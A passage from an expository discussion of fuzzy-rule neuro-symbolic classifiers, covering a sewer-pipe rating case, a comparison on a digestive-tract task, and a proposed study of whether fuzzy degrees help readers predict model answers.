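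Nearly all of the improvement therefore remained without the fuzzy degrees. Some of the improvement may not come from the rules either, because the system learned from both the inspection codes and the ratings, while the direct network learned only from the ratings. The test also had few serious cases, and the system correctly rated only 1 of the 13 pipes with a rating of 4.

The names did make one of its errors easy to trace. A pipe with roots got a rating of 3 instead of 4 because the network detected almost no sign of the code "inspection abandoned". Two of the rules differ only in this code, so the same roots count as more serious if the inspection was abandoned. An engineer can ask whether that is sensible. Roots that stop the camera may be worse, or the inspector may have given up for some other reason.

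Fuzzy degrees may matter more where rounding discards a lot of information, as it seems to in NeSyFOLD. They also let gradient descent train the rules and the network together, though joint training is one of the conditions under which leakage arises. In the digestive-tract system, the fuzzy rules did better than a nearest-neighbour method with the same number of prototypes (an AUC of 0.85 against 0.82 with 15 prototypes per class). However, the linear classifier in the earlier table did at least as well as the fuzzy rules on every task.

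None of these studies measured whether the degrees help a reader. To find out, researchers could build three models from the same named concepts, one using fuzzy rules, one using crisp rules and one using an ordinary list of weights, and ask people to predict each model's answers.
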